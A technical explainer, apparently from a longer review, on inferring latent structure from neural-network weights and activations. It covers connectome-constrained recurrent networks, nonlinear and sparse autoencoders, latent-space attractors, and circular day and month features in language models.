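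Networks can have similar activations but different weights. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, on four tasks. Harder tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their weights less alike, so someone who compared only the weights would have concluded that the solutions were diverging.

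### From a known connectome to activity

Neuroscientists usually make this comparison by trying to predict neurons' activity from their connection weights. A connectome gives the connections, but not each neuron's gain (how strongly it responds to its input) or resting level. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a conference abstract, studied how much these unknowns matter. They treated one recurrent network as the brain and built a second with the same connections but unknown single-neuron properties. They then adjusted those properties until the second network reproduced the activity of a few recorded neurons in the first. Two of the networks used fruit fly connectomes, one from the larva's motor system and one from the adult's sense of direction.

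With a small number of recordings, the second network predicted the unrecorded neurons well above chance. The number needed depended on how many dimensions the activity had, not on how many neurons there were. Without the connectome, the same recordings did not yield successful predictions, so wiring and recordings provide different information. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes the theoretical work as showing that one wiring diagram permits many patterns of activity, and that recordings from a small subset of neurons can be used to tell which one occurs.

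This probably depends on feedback. In a recurrent network, an unrecorded neuron influences the recorded ones, so their activity carries information about its gain. The hidden units of a one-layer autoencoder do not influence each other. Recording one reveals nothing about the gain of another, so the experimenter would have to record every hidden unit or also use the outputs.

A low-dimensional map of neurons' wiring can sometimes predict their activity better than the full wiring. *Predicting Neural Activity from Connectome Embedding Spaces* reports that a simple linear model based on such a map explained 68 per cent of the variance in how similar neurons' activity was, compared with 56 per cent for similarly simple models that used the full wiring. Each point on the map represents a neuron, so the result supports reading structure from weights in general but does not test whether the shape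 of a latent variable can be recovered.

### A comparison protocol

An experimenter who knows the latent variable can compare all three methods on one network as follows.

1. **Save the starting weights and set aside some inputs.** The untrained network provides a baseline for the weight plot, the activation plot and the probe. The held-out inputs should cover the whole latent space.

2. **Remove the stretch from both plots.** For the decoder rows, apply the repair and the controls described for weights. For the activations, rescale the code so that it has variance 1 in every direction. On an ideal ring the two sets of points then match: apart from one overall rotation or reflection and a change of scale, the sample at θ = z_k lands on the point for channel k. The remaining distance between matched points is a better measure of agreement than a visual comparison.

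3. **Plot the same number of points.** Choose m samples for the activation plot, and try the same range of neighbour counts in Isomap. Otherwise the activations may look more ring-like only because there are more of them.

4. **Change the inputs.** Feed the network white noise, then feed it held-out inputs after shuffling each channel's values across samples. The loop should disappear from the activations both times. If it survives, the mapping method is probably creating it.

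5. **Train the probe with proper baselines.** Predict cos θ and sin θ, and compare the score with those for the raw inputs, the untrained encoder and random targets. Use many more labelled samples than hidden units. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, showed that an unpenalised probe on PCA codes does especially badly when the two numbers are about equal, so a comparison between autoencoders of different sizes may reflect the number of labels. If the probe has a penalty, report the results for several strengths.

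6. **Intervene on the code.** Replace the activations for one angle, along the probe's directions, with those for another. The correct new output is known from the tuning curves, so the experimenter can measure the error directly. After deleting a direction, train a new probe before concluding that the information is gone.

7. **Look for the cause of any disagreement.** A loop only in the activations suggests that the channels mix the latent variable instead of being tuned to places along it. A loop only in the weights suggests that the inputs do not each correspond to one place on the loop. If only the probe succeeds, check its score on the untrained encoder first.

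## Nonlinear and deep autoencoders

A linear autoencoder learns the principal subspace, and only the invertible matrix A varies by chance. A nonlinear hidden layer removes most of the freedom in A, which makes the weights easier to compare between runs, but the covariance of the data is no longer guaranteed to determine what the network learns.

### The ambiguity that remains

In a linear network, the decoder can undo any mixing of the code because nothing happens to the code between the two matrices. A nonlinear φ acts on each hidden unit separately, so φ(A⁻¹z) is generally not A⁻¹φ(z), and mixing two units changes the output. Only a few harmless changes are left:

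- Reordering the hidden units changes nothing, as long as the rows of W_in, the biases and the columns of W_out all move together.
- For tanh, flipping the sign of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights changes nothing, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).
- ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, satisfies ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore has no effect. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth describe this as an A that has shrunk to a diagonal matrix with positive entries.

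Reordering and sign flips preserve all distances between decoder rows, so in a tanh network they cannot hide a ring. Rescaling ReLU units can hide one, because it stretches the plot along its axes. Rescaling each unit so that its encoder and decoder weights have equal length corrects this. For example, if a unit's encoder weights have length 2 and its decoder weights have length 8, doubling the first and halving the second makes both 4. An L2 penalty on the weights balances the lengths during training. Without one, the imbalance may grow. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth saw the same drift towards larger decoder weights in preliminary simulations of ReLU autoencoders.

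The repair for linear networks removes every stretch from W_out. This is not justified in a ReLU network, because most stretches there are part of the function the network computes.

The weights regain some freedom in two cases. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line (tanh 0.1 is 0.0997), so a tanh network with small encoder weights and large decoder weights is nearly linear, and A is nearly free again. The second case is a ReLU unit that is never active, which can have any outgoing weights. These weights add a meaningless coordinate to every decoder row, so an analyst should delete such units before measuring distances.

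### Two factors, one of them invisible to covariance

The weights of a linear autoencoder cannot show whether the latent values form a circle or a filled disc with the same covariance. The weights of a nonlinear autoencoder might, because its loss depends on more than covariance. In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) worked out when training uses information beyond the covariance.

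Each of their inputs depends on two latent factors, which are called a and b here:

x = a u + S(b v + n).

The vectors u and v have random directions in the m-dimensional input space and length about 1, and n is independent standard Gaussian noise in every channel. The matrix S shrinks the direction v by a factor of √(1 + ⟨b²⟩), which cancels the extra variance that b adds. Both latent factors have mean zero.

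The variance of the inputs is then 1 + ⟨a²⟩ along u and 1 in every direction perpendicular to u, including v. If a and b were correlated, the covariance matrix would also contain a term linking u and v. Conde Mendes and colleagues chose factors that depend on each other but have ⟨ab⟩ = 0, so the covariance matrix does not depend on v.

In the main example, a is drawn from a standard Gaussian. The factor b equals −√2 when a is within 0.674 of zero and +√2 otherwise, so each value occurs half the time. The value of a determines b exactly, but their correlation is zero because b is the same for a and −a.

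Conde Mendes and colleagues classify such relationships by their correlation exponent, the smallest k for which ⟨aᵏb⟩ is not zero. Ordinary correlation means k = 1. The example has k = 2, since b is high when a is large in either direction, and ⟨a²b⟩ is about 1.2. If b = a³ − 3a, again with Gaussian a, then k = 3. The exponent is infinite if the two factors are independent, but it can also be infinite when they are dependent, as when b is |a| multiplied by a random sign.

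### Why ReLU and tanh recover different factors

The autoencoder has one hidden unit, no biases and tied weights, meaning that the same vector w serves as encoder and decoder:

y = w φ(w·x).

The overlaps α = w·u and β = w·v measure how closely w lines up with u and v. When w has length 1, they are the cosines of the angles between the vectors. At the start of training w is random and both overlaps are around 1/√m, which is close to zero when there are many channels. Conde Mendes and colleagues count a direction as recovered if its overlap reaches a size that does not shrink as m grows. They call this standard weak recovery.

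Write z = w·x for the number that reaches the hidden unit. If w has length 1, expanding the square gives

‖x − wφ(z)‖² = ‖x‖² + φ(z)² − 2zφ(z).

Only the last two terms depend on w, and w affects them only through the distribution of z. For a linear unit they add up to −z², so training amounts to PCA and w ends up along u, the direction with the most variance. Turning w towards v does not lower the loss, since the inputs vary no more along v than pure noise would. Even with a finite sample, the linear unit's w overlaps with v no more than expected by chance.

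For ReLU, the two terms add up to −z² when z is positive and to zero otherwise. Suppose w already points along u and k = 2, so b is high whenever a is far from zero. Tilting w slightly towards v adds a little of b to z, so large positive values of z become larger and large negative values move closer to zero. For a linear unit, the effects of these two changes on the loss cancel. A ReLU unit outputs zero when z is negative, so only the change on the positive side affects its loss, and the tilt lowers it.

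A tanh unit cannot use this asymmetry. The expression φ(z)² − 2zφ(z) has the same value at z and −z, so the two sides cancel as they do for a linear unit. But tanh can use an exponent of 3. With b = a³ − 3a, the tilt pushes extreme values of z outwards on both sides and pulls moderate values in. The variance stays the same to first order, but the tails change, and a tanh unit's loss depends on the tails. A ReLU unit does not learn this factor, because its loss depends only on the variance on the positive side, which also stays the same to first order.

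The table summarises the results for several activation functions. ELU, Swish and GELU are smoother relatives of ReLU.

| Activation φ | Recovers u | Recovers v when k = 2 | Recovers v when k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | yes | no | no |
| z² | no | no | no |
| ReLU | yes | yes | not always |
| tanh | yes | not always | yes |
| ELU, Swish, sigmoid, GELU | yes | yes | yes |

Conde Mendes and colleagues found that recovery fails for some latent distributions. With tanh, it fails at k = 2 if b is an even function of a Gaussian a, as in their main example. If ⟨a³b⟩ is also nonzero, tanh can use that correlation. With ReLU, recovery fails at k = 3 for b = a³ − 3a, but other factors with the same exponent may have a nonzero ⟨a⁴b⟩, which ReLU can use.

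The square fails because its loss terms are z⁴ − 2z³. Turning w towards u spreads z out and raises the average of z⁴, so training does not move w towards u.

These results assume unlimited training data and a fixed length for w. Some of the positive results can fail if w is much longer. The theorem also requires a smooth φ, so it strictly covers only smooth approximations of ReLU and ELU. The results also assume a network without biases. A bias would move tanh off centre and break the symmetry that hides v when k = 2, so the failure does not extend to every tanh network.

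### How much data this takes

Training recovers the two directions in sequence. At first α grows exponentially, because u has extra variance. The growth of β depends on α² when k = 2 and on α³ when k = 3, so it becomes substantial only once α is no longer tiny. Since α starts near 1/√m, the whole process takes time proportional to log m. Conde Mendes and colleagues estimate that this requires about m log m fresh examples, compared with at least m^1.5 for a unit such as z². Ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 15,000 examples against 89,000 for 2,000 channels.

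They also analysed training on a fixed set of T examples. A linear unit begins to recover u when T/m exceeds 1/⟨a²⟩², which is 1 in the main example. Approximate message passing, a specialised algorithm, recovers both directions above the same threshold if the exponent is finite and at least 2. Many theorists believe that this algorithm does as well as any efficient method can. All the nonlinear autoencoders that recovered v needed more examples than this algorithm, and they also needed more examples than a linear unit to detect u.

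The simulations used 2,000 channels and 30 random datasets for each setting. The linear unit and a tanh unit with a rescaled input, tanh(z/4), never overlapped with v more than expected by chance. ReLU, ELU, Swish, sigmoid and GELU units all did, given enough examples. The results closely matched predictions from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. For tanh without the rescaling, the simulations did not match the predictions.

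Recovery can be quite incomplete. For the main example with unlimited data, the best ReLU weights can be calculated directly, and they have a cosine of about 0.98 with u but only about 0.2 with v. As a result, w looks like a slightly distorted u. To isolate v, one could train a linear autoencoder on the same data, which gives u alone, and subtract the u component from w. With few examples, sampling errors in the two learned vectors could easily be larger than the remainder.

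### Why the loss is higher

The linear unit has the lower reconstruction loss in this comparison, on both the training set and new inputs. This is because the decoder can only output multiples of w, and the multiple closest to x is the orthogonal projection of x onto w, which a linear unit with w of length 1 computes. A nonlinear unit computes a different multiple, so its error is larger. The linear unit's w also points in the best direction, u, which has the most variance.

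In the main example, the total variance is m + 1. The best linear unit removes 2 of this, while the best ReLU unit removes about 1.02. ReLU returns zero for half of the inputs, and the gain from tilting towards v is much smaller than the resulting loss.

Conde Mendes and colleagues then tested the weights on a classification task. They labeled each input x by the sign of x·v and predicted the label from the sign of x·w. The ReLU and ELU weights did better than guessing, but the linear weights did not. With enough examples, ReLU also beat ELU despite having a higher reconstruction loss, so choosing between the two networks by test loss would select the worse classifier.

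However, the labels in this task depend only on v. On a task that depended on u, the linear weights would do best. Nonlinear autoencoders also don't generally reconstruct worse. The decoder here maps a single number to a point on a straight line, whereas a deeper decoder can map it to a point on a curve that follows the data, so its loss can be lower than that of PCA.

### What one matrix shows in a deep network

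A deep autoencoder has several layers on each side of the code. If the layers are all linear, multiplying the decoder matrices gives a single matrix with one row per channel, as before. If there are nonlinearities between the layers, no single matrix describes the decoder. In a ReLU network, each pattern of active and inactive units has its own linear map, and a hundred hidden units have 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, though most never occur.

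The last decoder matrix, which drives the output channels, is still informative about those channels. Let H′ contain the mean-subtracted activations of the last hidden layer for all training inputs, and let X′ contain the mean-subtracted inputs. If the output layer is linear and has an L2 penalty of strength λ, setting its gradient to zero gives

W_last = X′H′ᵀ(H′H′ᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

Row k of this matrix is the response of channel k across the training set, multiplied by a matrix that is the same for every channel. Channels with similar tuning curves therefore have similar rows, however many layers come before. Two channels with different reconstructions must have different rows. So if the channels are tuned to places on a ring and the network reconstructs them well, their rows form a closed loop, although the loop may be heavily distorted. This probably helps explain why the expected shapes appeared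 in Farrell and colleagues' simulations with tanh units.

But we can't tell from the last matrix alone how the code affects the output. Suppose the last hidden layer produces cos t and sin t, and the output is M(cos t, sin t)ᵀ for some fixed matrix M. If t covers a full turn in one network and only half a turn in another, the reconstructions form a loop in the first and an open arc in the second. The last matrix is M in both, so the difference comes from the earlier layers.

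Images have the same problem, because a pixel is not tuned to a position on a latent variable the way Farrell's channels are. If an object rotates, the rows of the last matrix may show which pixels tend to change together, but the angle affects the pixels through all the layers of the decoder.

The code can also have a different shape from the data. *Autoencoding Dynamics* (2025) describes an autoencoder that compresses each point on a circle into a single number. No continuous encoder can do this without giving two different points the same code. The trained encoder cut the circle open near one point, leaving a gap there in the reconstruction. Someone who saw only the codes would conclude that the latent variable lay on a line segment.

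### Reading the weights by running the network

One way to take all the layers into account is to run the network on its own output. Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, start with a code z, decode it, encode the result and repeat:

z_{t+1} = f(z_t), where f(z) = E(D(z)).

E is the whole encoder and D the whole decoder. At each point z in the code space, the vector f(z) − z gives the direction and length of the next step. If the starting codes are random noise, the procedure needs no data, so any structure that appears must come from the weights.

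The sequence settles down if f is a contraction, meaning that for some constant C below 1,

‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖ ≤ C ‖z₁ − z₂‖

for every pair of codes. By a theorem of Banach, there is then exactly one code that f leaves unchanged, and every sequence converges to it. Trained networks usually contract only in some regions, so they can have several such fixed points. A fixed point is an attractor if all the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the matrix of f's derivatives at that point, are below 1 in absolute value. Nearby codes then converge to it. If each step multiplies the remaining distance by 0.9, reducing the distance a thousandfold takes 66 steps.

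Fumero and colleagues argue that ordinary training encourages contraction. Small starting weights, weight penalties and narrow codes all limit how strongly f can respond to changes in z. Training on noisy or partly hidden inputs has the same effect, because the network learns to return the same output for slightly different inputs.

A linear autoencoder shows how much this method can miss. Without a penalty, W_in W_out is the identity matrix at the optimum, so every code is a fixed point. With an L2 penalty and an averaged loss, each step multiplies the code's component along a principal direction of variance κ by 1 − λ/κ. In the eight-channel ring with λ = 0.5, this factor is 0.875 for the slow pair of waves and 0.5 for the fast pair. After ten steps, 26 per cent of the slow pair remains, compared with 0.1 per cent of the fast pair. Eventually every code converges to a single attractor,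 which decodes to the average input and doesn't show the ring, even though the ring is plainly visible in the decoder rows.

### Thirty image autoencoders

Fumero and colleagues trained 30 convolutional autoencoders on three small-image datasets, CIFAR, MNIST and FashionMNIST. They varied the bottleneck, which is the number of values in the code, from 2 to 512. For each network, they started from the codes of training images and applied f repeatedly until the codes converged. They then decoded the resulting attractors and measured each one's cosine similarity to the closest training image, which they call the memorisation coefficient.

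With bottlenecks from 2 to 16, the attractors closely resembled training images, and the networks reconstructed new images poorly. With larger bottlenecks, the attractors resembled training images less, and the test error fell. The attractors of networks with lower test error also varied along more directions in image space.

This kind of memorisation appeared in networks too constrained to fit their data, unlike ordinary overfitting, in which a large network learns a few examples too well. Fumero and colleagues reported a similar pattern when they changed the number of training images to produce overfitting.

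They also followed an MNIST network with a bottleneck of 128 during training. At first, all the starting codes they tried converged to a single attractor. The number of attractors then grew, and for training and test images it levelled off at about the same time as the test error. The memorisation coefficient was high in the first passes through the data and decreased later. Attractors reached from noise gradually came to resemble those reached from training images.

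"Memorisation" may be too strong a word for some of these results. A network that has just begun training and has only one attractor has probably not stored a particular image. A blurred average digit can have a high cosine similarity with some training image, especially when pixel values are never negative. Comparing the attractors with held-out images as well would help distinguish a memorised image from a blurred average. A memorised image should be much closer to its training example than to any held-out image, whereas a blurred average should be about as close to held-out images as to training images.

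Older and clearer evidence shows that autoencoders can store individual examples. Fumero and colleagues trace it to experiments by Zhang and colleagues in 2019 and Radhakrishnan and colleagues in 2020, who trained very large autoencoders on few examples. Repeatedly applying such a network to an input can retrieve a training example, much as an associative memory completes a stored pattern from a fragment. Jiang and Pehlevan analysed this mathematically in 2020 for shallow networks with sigmoid units. These earlier studies iterated the map from input to output, while Fumero and colleagues iterate in the space of codes.

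### Large vision models

The data-free test used the autoencoder inside Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works on compressed images. Fumero and colleagues drew 4,096 random codes, as many as the code space has dimensions, and ran each to an attractor. They tried to rebuild the codes of 500 test images from each of six datasets, including satellite and medical images, as combinations of a small number of attractors. For comparison, they tried the same with an equal number of random perpendicular directions.

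The attractors gave lower errors on all six datasets. The weights therefore hold information about images that the procedure can extract without any input. But random directions are a weak baseline. They do not resemble image codes, so almost any set of image-like patterns would probably beat them. A stronger baseline would be the same random codes after a single pass through f, which would show whether running to convergence adds anything.

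In a second experiment, Fumero and colleagues tested whether an image's path to an attractor can be used to detect that the image is unlike the training data. They used a masked autoencoder, a vision model that learns to fill in hidden parts of images, trained on ImageNet. They computed the attractors of 2,000 training images, then scored each test image by the average distance between the codes along its path and the nearest of these attractors. The baseline score was the average distance between the test image's original code and those of its 2,000 nearest neighbours in the training set.

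In the table, AUROC is the probability that a random image from the other dataset gets a higher score than a random ImageNet image, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of images from the other dataset that are classified as ImageNet images when the threshold accepts 95 per cent of ImageNet images.

| Other dataset | AUROC, paths | AUROC, baseline | False positives, paths | False positives, baseline |
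|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 91.2% | 42.6% | 29.6% | 100% |
| Places365 | 91.0% | 32.4% | 30.0% | 100% |
| Texture | 92.6% | 89.4% | 25.9% | 34.5% |
| iNaturalist | 91.3% | 68.6% | 29.9% | 86.4% |

The paths separate the datasets well. The size of the improvement is less informative, because the baseline did worse than guessing on two of the four datasets. Averaging over 2,000 neighbours also blurs the local differences that a nearest-neighbour method normally relies on. Unlike the Stable Diffusion test, this one needs training images.

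### Attractors and latent variables

Fumero and colleagues interpret attractors as peaks in the distribution of codes. They build on Alain and Bengio's 2014 result that a denoising autoencoder trained with very little noise moves its inputs towards regions where data are more common. The new theorem extends the idea to other autoencoders, but it requires f to be a contraction throughout a convex region that contains all of f's fixed points. By Banach's theorem, such a region has only one fixed point, so if a network has many attractors, the new theorem can at best describe the neighbourhood of one attractor at a time.

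A ring shows why attractors can be a poor guide to a latent variable. If an autoencoder reconstructs every angle perfectly, every code on the ring is a fixed point. None of them is an attractor in the strict sense, because a small shift along the ring persists. Now suppose the network returns θ + 0.01 sin 3θ for an angle θ in radians, an error of at most 0.6 degrees. If its output is repeatedly fed back in, almost every starting angle ends up at 60, 180 or 300 degrees. An analyst would find three attractors and might conclude that the data had three clusters, even though every angle was equally common.

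In other networks, the attractors are stored examples. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a related idea to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. The method repeatedly adds noise to an image and removes it. Each round adds only part of the noise, because full noise would erase the previous image and the model would draw a new sample. Moderate amounts of noise led to simple memorised items such as logos and web templates, and larger amounts led to more detailed memorised images.

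So an attractor may be a stored example, a typical one or a by-product of small reconstruction errors, and none of these gives the shape of a latent variable. How fast the codes move is more promising. In the ring example, codes along the ring move by at most 0.01 radians per step. If codes off the ring return to it quickly, the slow codes cover the whole ring long before they gather at three points. In Fumero and colleagues' plots of networks with two-number codes, the arrows similarly vanish where the data are dense. An experimenter could collect the slow codes of a network trained on Farrell's inputs, map them with Isomap and check whether they form the ring, segment, cylinder or torus that generated the data.

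## Decoder directions in sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study language models routinely interpret autoencoder weights. Each layer of a language model produces a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Researchers collect millions of these vectors and train a sparse autoencoder to reproduce them. They treat each column of the decoder matrix as the direction of one feature, such as "this token names a month".

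Farrell plots the rows of W_out, one for each input channel, because the channels are tuned to the angle. For the sparse autoencoders in this section, the input channels are coordinates of a language model's activation vector, and a single coordinate often has no clear meaning. Plotting the columns of W_out instead gives one point for each hidden unit.

### The loss and the rotations it rules out

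The encoder and decoder have the same form as in the simplest autoencoder, but N is larger than m. The networks of Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, have 512 channels and 8,192 hidden units. With so many units, the network could simply copy its input, so training has to limit how many are active at once. One way is to use ReLU for φ and penalise the total activation:

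L = ‖x − y‖² + λ Σᵢ hᵢ.

This is called an L1 penalty. TopK instead keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. Either way, each output is the bias plus a weighted sum of a few columns of W_out. The columns usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could halve h and double W_out, which would lower the L1 penalty without changing the output.

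Unlike an ordinary linear autoencoder, a sparse one can't rotate its code freely. Suppose some inputs have the code (1, 0) and others (0, 1). A rotation by 45 degrees turns these into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first code now has two active units and an L1 penalty of 1.41 instead of 1, and the second contains a negative number, which ReLU cannot produce. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) points out that the hidden units can still change order.

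This does not prove that only one set of columns fits the data. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains a classical condition based on the spark of W_out, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If two codes with at most k active units each give the same output, their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, and W_out maps it to zero. When the spark is greater than 2k, that difference must be zero, so the codes are identical. A TopK network that reconstructs perfectly with exact sparsity meets the condition, so its columns are unique apart from order and scale. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) allows small errors and proves, under further assumptions, that two trained networks have nearly the same columns apart from order and sign.

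A circular latent variable can easily violate the spark condition. Any three columns in the same plane are linearly dependent, so if a network uses three or more columns for one circle, the spark is at most 3 and the guarantee holds only for k = 1.

### Five variables in two dimensions

The idea behind these networks is that a language model stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how this could work in a small network,

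h = Wx and y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each coordinate of x is a separate variable that is usually zero, and column k of W is the direction that represents variable k. The decoder matrix is Wᵀ, so these columns are also its rows, and plotting them gives the same kind of weight plot as Farrell's.

With five variables and two hidden units, the directions the network learned depended on how often the variables were zero. When they were rarely zero, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not represent the others. When each was zero 80 per cent of the time, it represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, and their directions formed a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for representing more variables than there are hidden units.

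An autoencoder with one hidden unit can store two variables with little error if both are usually 0. Suppose the encoder and decoder share the weights W = (1, −1). The input (1, 0) gives h = 1, the decoder computes (1, −1), and ReLU turns this into (1, 0). The autoencoder also reconstructs (0, 1) correctly, but it fails on (1, 1) because the two contributions to h cancel. If each variable is independently 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, the average squared error is 0.02. Storing only the first variable and always outputting the average of the second would give an error of 0.09.

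Like the ring from the thermometers around a lake, the pentagon does not reflect an underlying angle, and its neighbouring variables are not even related. Training several networks should help to distinguish the pentagon from a ring of tuned channels, because tuned channels should keep the same neighbours in every run, while interchangeable variables could appear around the pentagon in any order.

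A sparse autoencoder is meant to reverse this compression. If a language model's activations are sums of feature directions, the autoencoder's decoder columns should match those directions.

### How a circle spreads over many columns

A single direction can't represent an angle. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU networks on points from a circle, using an L1 penalty. In networks with 4, 8 and 24 hidden units, the decoder columns spread around the circle, and each hidden unit was active on one arc. Training therefore gave the hidden units tuning curves, which Farrell's input channels have by construction.

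More columns lower the loss because they reduce the average sum of activations. Suppose columns of length 1 are spaced Δ apart around a circle of radius 1, and each point is an exact weighted sum of its two nearest columns. At an angle φ from the midpoint between them, their activations add up to cos φ / cos(Δ/2). The average over the circle is tan(Δ/2) / (Δ/2), with Δ in radians, and it falls as Δ shrinks.

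| Columns | Spacing | Average total activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.05 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.006 |

The total can never fall below 1, so each further column reduces it by less. But if the circle is common in the data, even a small reduction may help more than a column for a rare feature would. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a network with 100 million hidden units learned only 3 million features, because one common curved feature took most of the units. They leave open whether this happens in practice. When they let the distance from the centre vary as well as the angle, their networks did not spread extra columns around the circle.

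A small, fixed group of columns can also represent a whole circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) trained a network with two hidden units on a circle. Both units had to be active on every input, which the decoder bias made possible by shifting the circle.

Real networks seem to fall between these two solutions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, and looked for curved features such as colour, temperature and the year. Reconstructing each shape took many more columns than the shape had dimensions, and the columns were partly redundant. For years, some hidden units responded to the last digit, and so became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. An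 analyst who expected one column for each stretch of the century would miss the periodic units.

### Circles for days and months

Since one curved feature may involve many columns, the analyst has to find which columns belong together. Engels and colleagues did this in five steps, and only the first used weights alone.

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Group decoder columns by cosine similarity | Weights |
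| Run the autoencoder with only one group's hidden units switched on | Weights and activations |
| Plot the partial reconstructions with PCA | Activations |
| Test whether the plot splits into simpler features | Activations |
| Colour each point by its token | Activations and text |

For GPT-2, an early language model, they split about 25,000 columns into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly 500 by eye. Three groups gave circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in the right order. For Mistral 7B, a larger model, they linked each of 65,536 columns to its two most similar columns, much as Isomap links neighbours. They then removed links with a cosine below 0.5 and treated each connected piece as a group. Days and months again gave circles.

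They also checked whether each shape needed two dimensions. A plane might contain two independent features, such as latitude and longitude, so they measured how much information one coordinate gives about the other and took the lowest value over all rotations. It might also contain features that are never active together, so they searched for a narrow band that held as many points as possible. On a combined score, the days ranked 9th of the 1,000 groups, the years 15th and the months 28th. Another way of combining the two tests moved the months down to 105th, so the ranking is only approximate.

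The circles appeared in the reconstructions, not in a plot of the columns. The grouping step may also miss circles. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees, so a flat circle needs at least six evenly spaced columns for neighbours to stay linked. The circles that Engels and colleagues found were closer to cones, with a shared direction representing how strongly the feature was present. A shared component would make the columns more similar, which may explain why the grouping worked.

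Bhalla and colleagues tested nine hidden units, three each for colours, days and temperature. Cosine similarity between the units' decoder columns did not separate the three sets, but measures of which units are active together did. One of these measures was an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of units tends to be active together or apart after accounting for the other units. Nine units are a small test, but there is a good reason for cosine similarity to fail. Columns that jointly span a plane may be perpendicular, and columns on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Measuring co-activation avoids this problem, but then even grouping the units requires activations.

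### Does the model use the circle?

Engels and colleagues tested this by asking Mistral and Llama 3 8B 49 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 correctly, and Llama answered 29. The researchers trained a probe to find a circle in the activations for the starting day, moved the activation to another day's position on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation.

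That circle came from a probe, so they repeated the test in Mistral with the plane they had found by grouping decoder columns. They measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a negative result means the new answer scored higher. At layer 8, the average was −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane and −2.58 with the probe's. When they applied the same two planes at layer 6, the average was −2.32 with the autoencoder's and 0.03 with the probe's. The weights therefore helped to locate a plane that affected the model's answers.

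GPT-2 also had a circle of days but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, about as many as expected from guessing, so a clear circle alone does not show that a model can calculate with it.

It also does not show that the latent variable is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, and took this as a sign of continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved them about as far as clock times did.

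They then moved the activation halfway to the next day and asked the model to predict an hour. This changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation equally far in a direction outside the circle, one that separated late from early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the activations also formed seven clusters after Gupta and colleagues removed the shift that each context applied to all seven days.

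The weekday circle is therefore better described as seven states in a cyclic order. Some places between the named points may still have meaning, since Engels and colleagues found that "winter" fell between December and January on Mistral's circle of months. Days are also discrete, so a continuous variable such as colour could behave differently.

### Do the same columns return?

If decoder columns describe the data, a second training run should produce them again. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK networks on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched the hidden units of each pair one to one to make the weights as similar as possible, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a unit as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

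This is a strict test, because two random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of Pythia 160M, typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. For Pythia, 42 per cent of 32,768 hidden units were shared, and for Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent of 131,000 were. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a network's units had no counterpart in any of the other eight networks. Longer training increased the overlap, and more hidden units or a larger k reduced it.

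Paulo and Belrose concluded that the columns are a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete, universal list of features. Many units that appeared in only one run still had a clear interpretation, so a plausible label for a unit doesn't show that its column will appear in another run.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got a more favourable result. They trained 96 TopK networks on GPT-2, each with 16,384 hidden units, and on average a decoder column reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, because the models and network sizes differed and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder columns. They also compared several types of network. In the table, "stable" columns reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs and "unstable" ones in at most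 5 per cent. JumpReLU gives each unit its own learned threshold.

| Type | Active units | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
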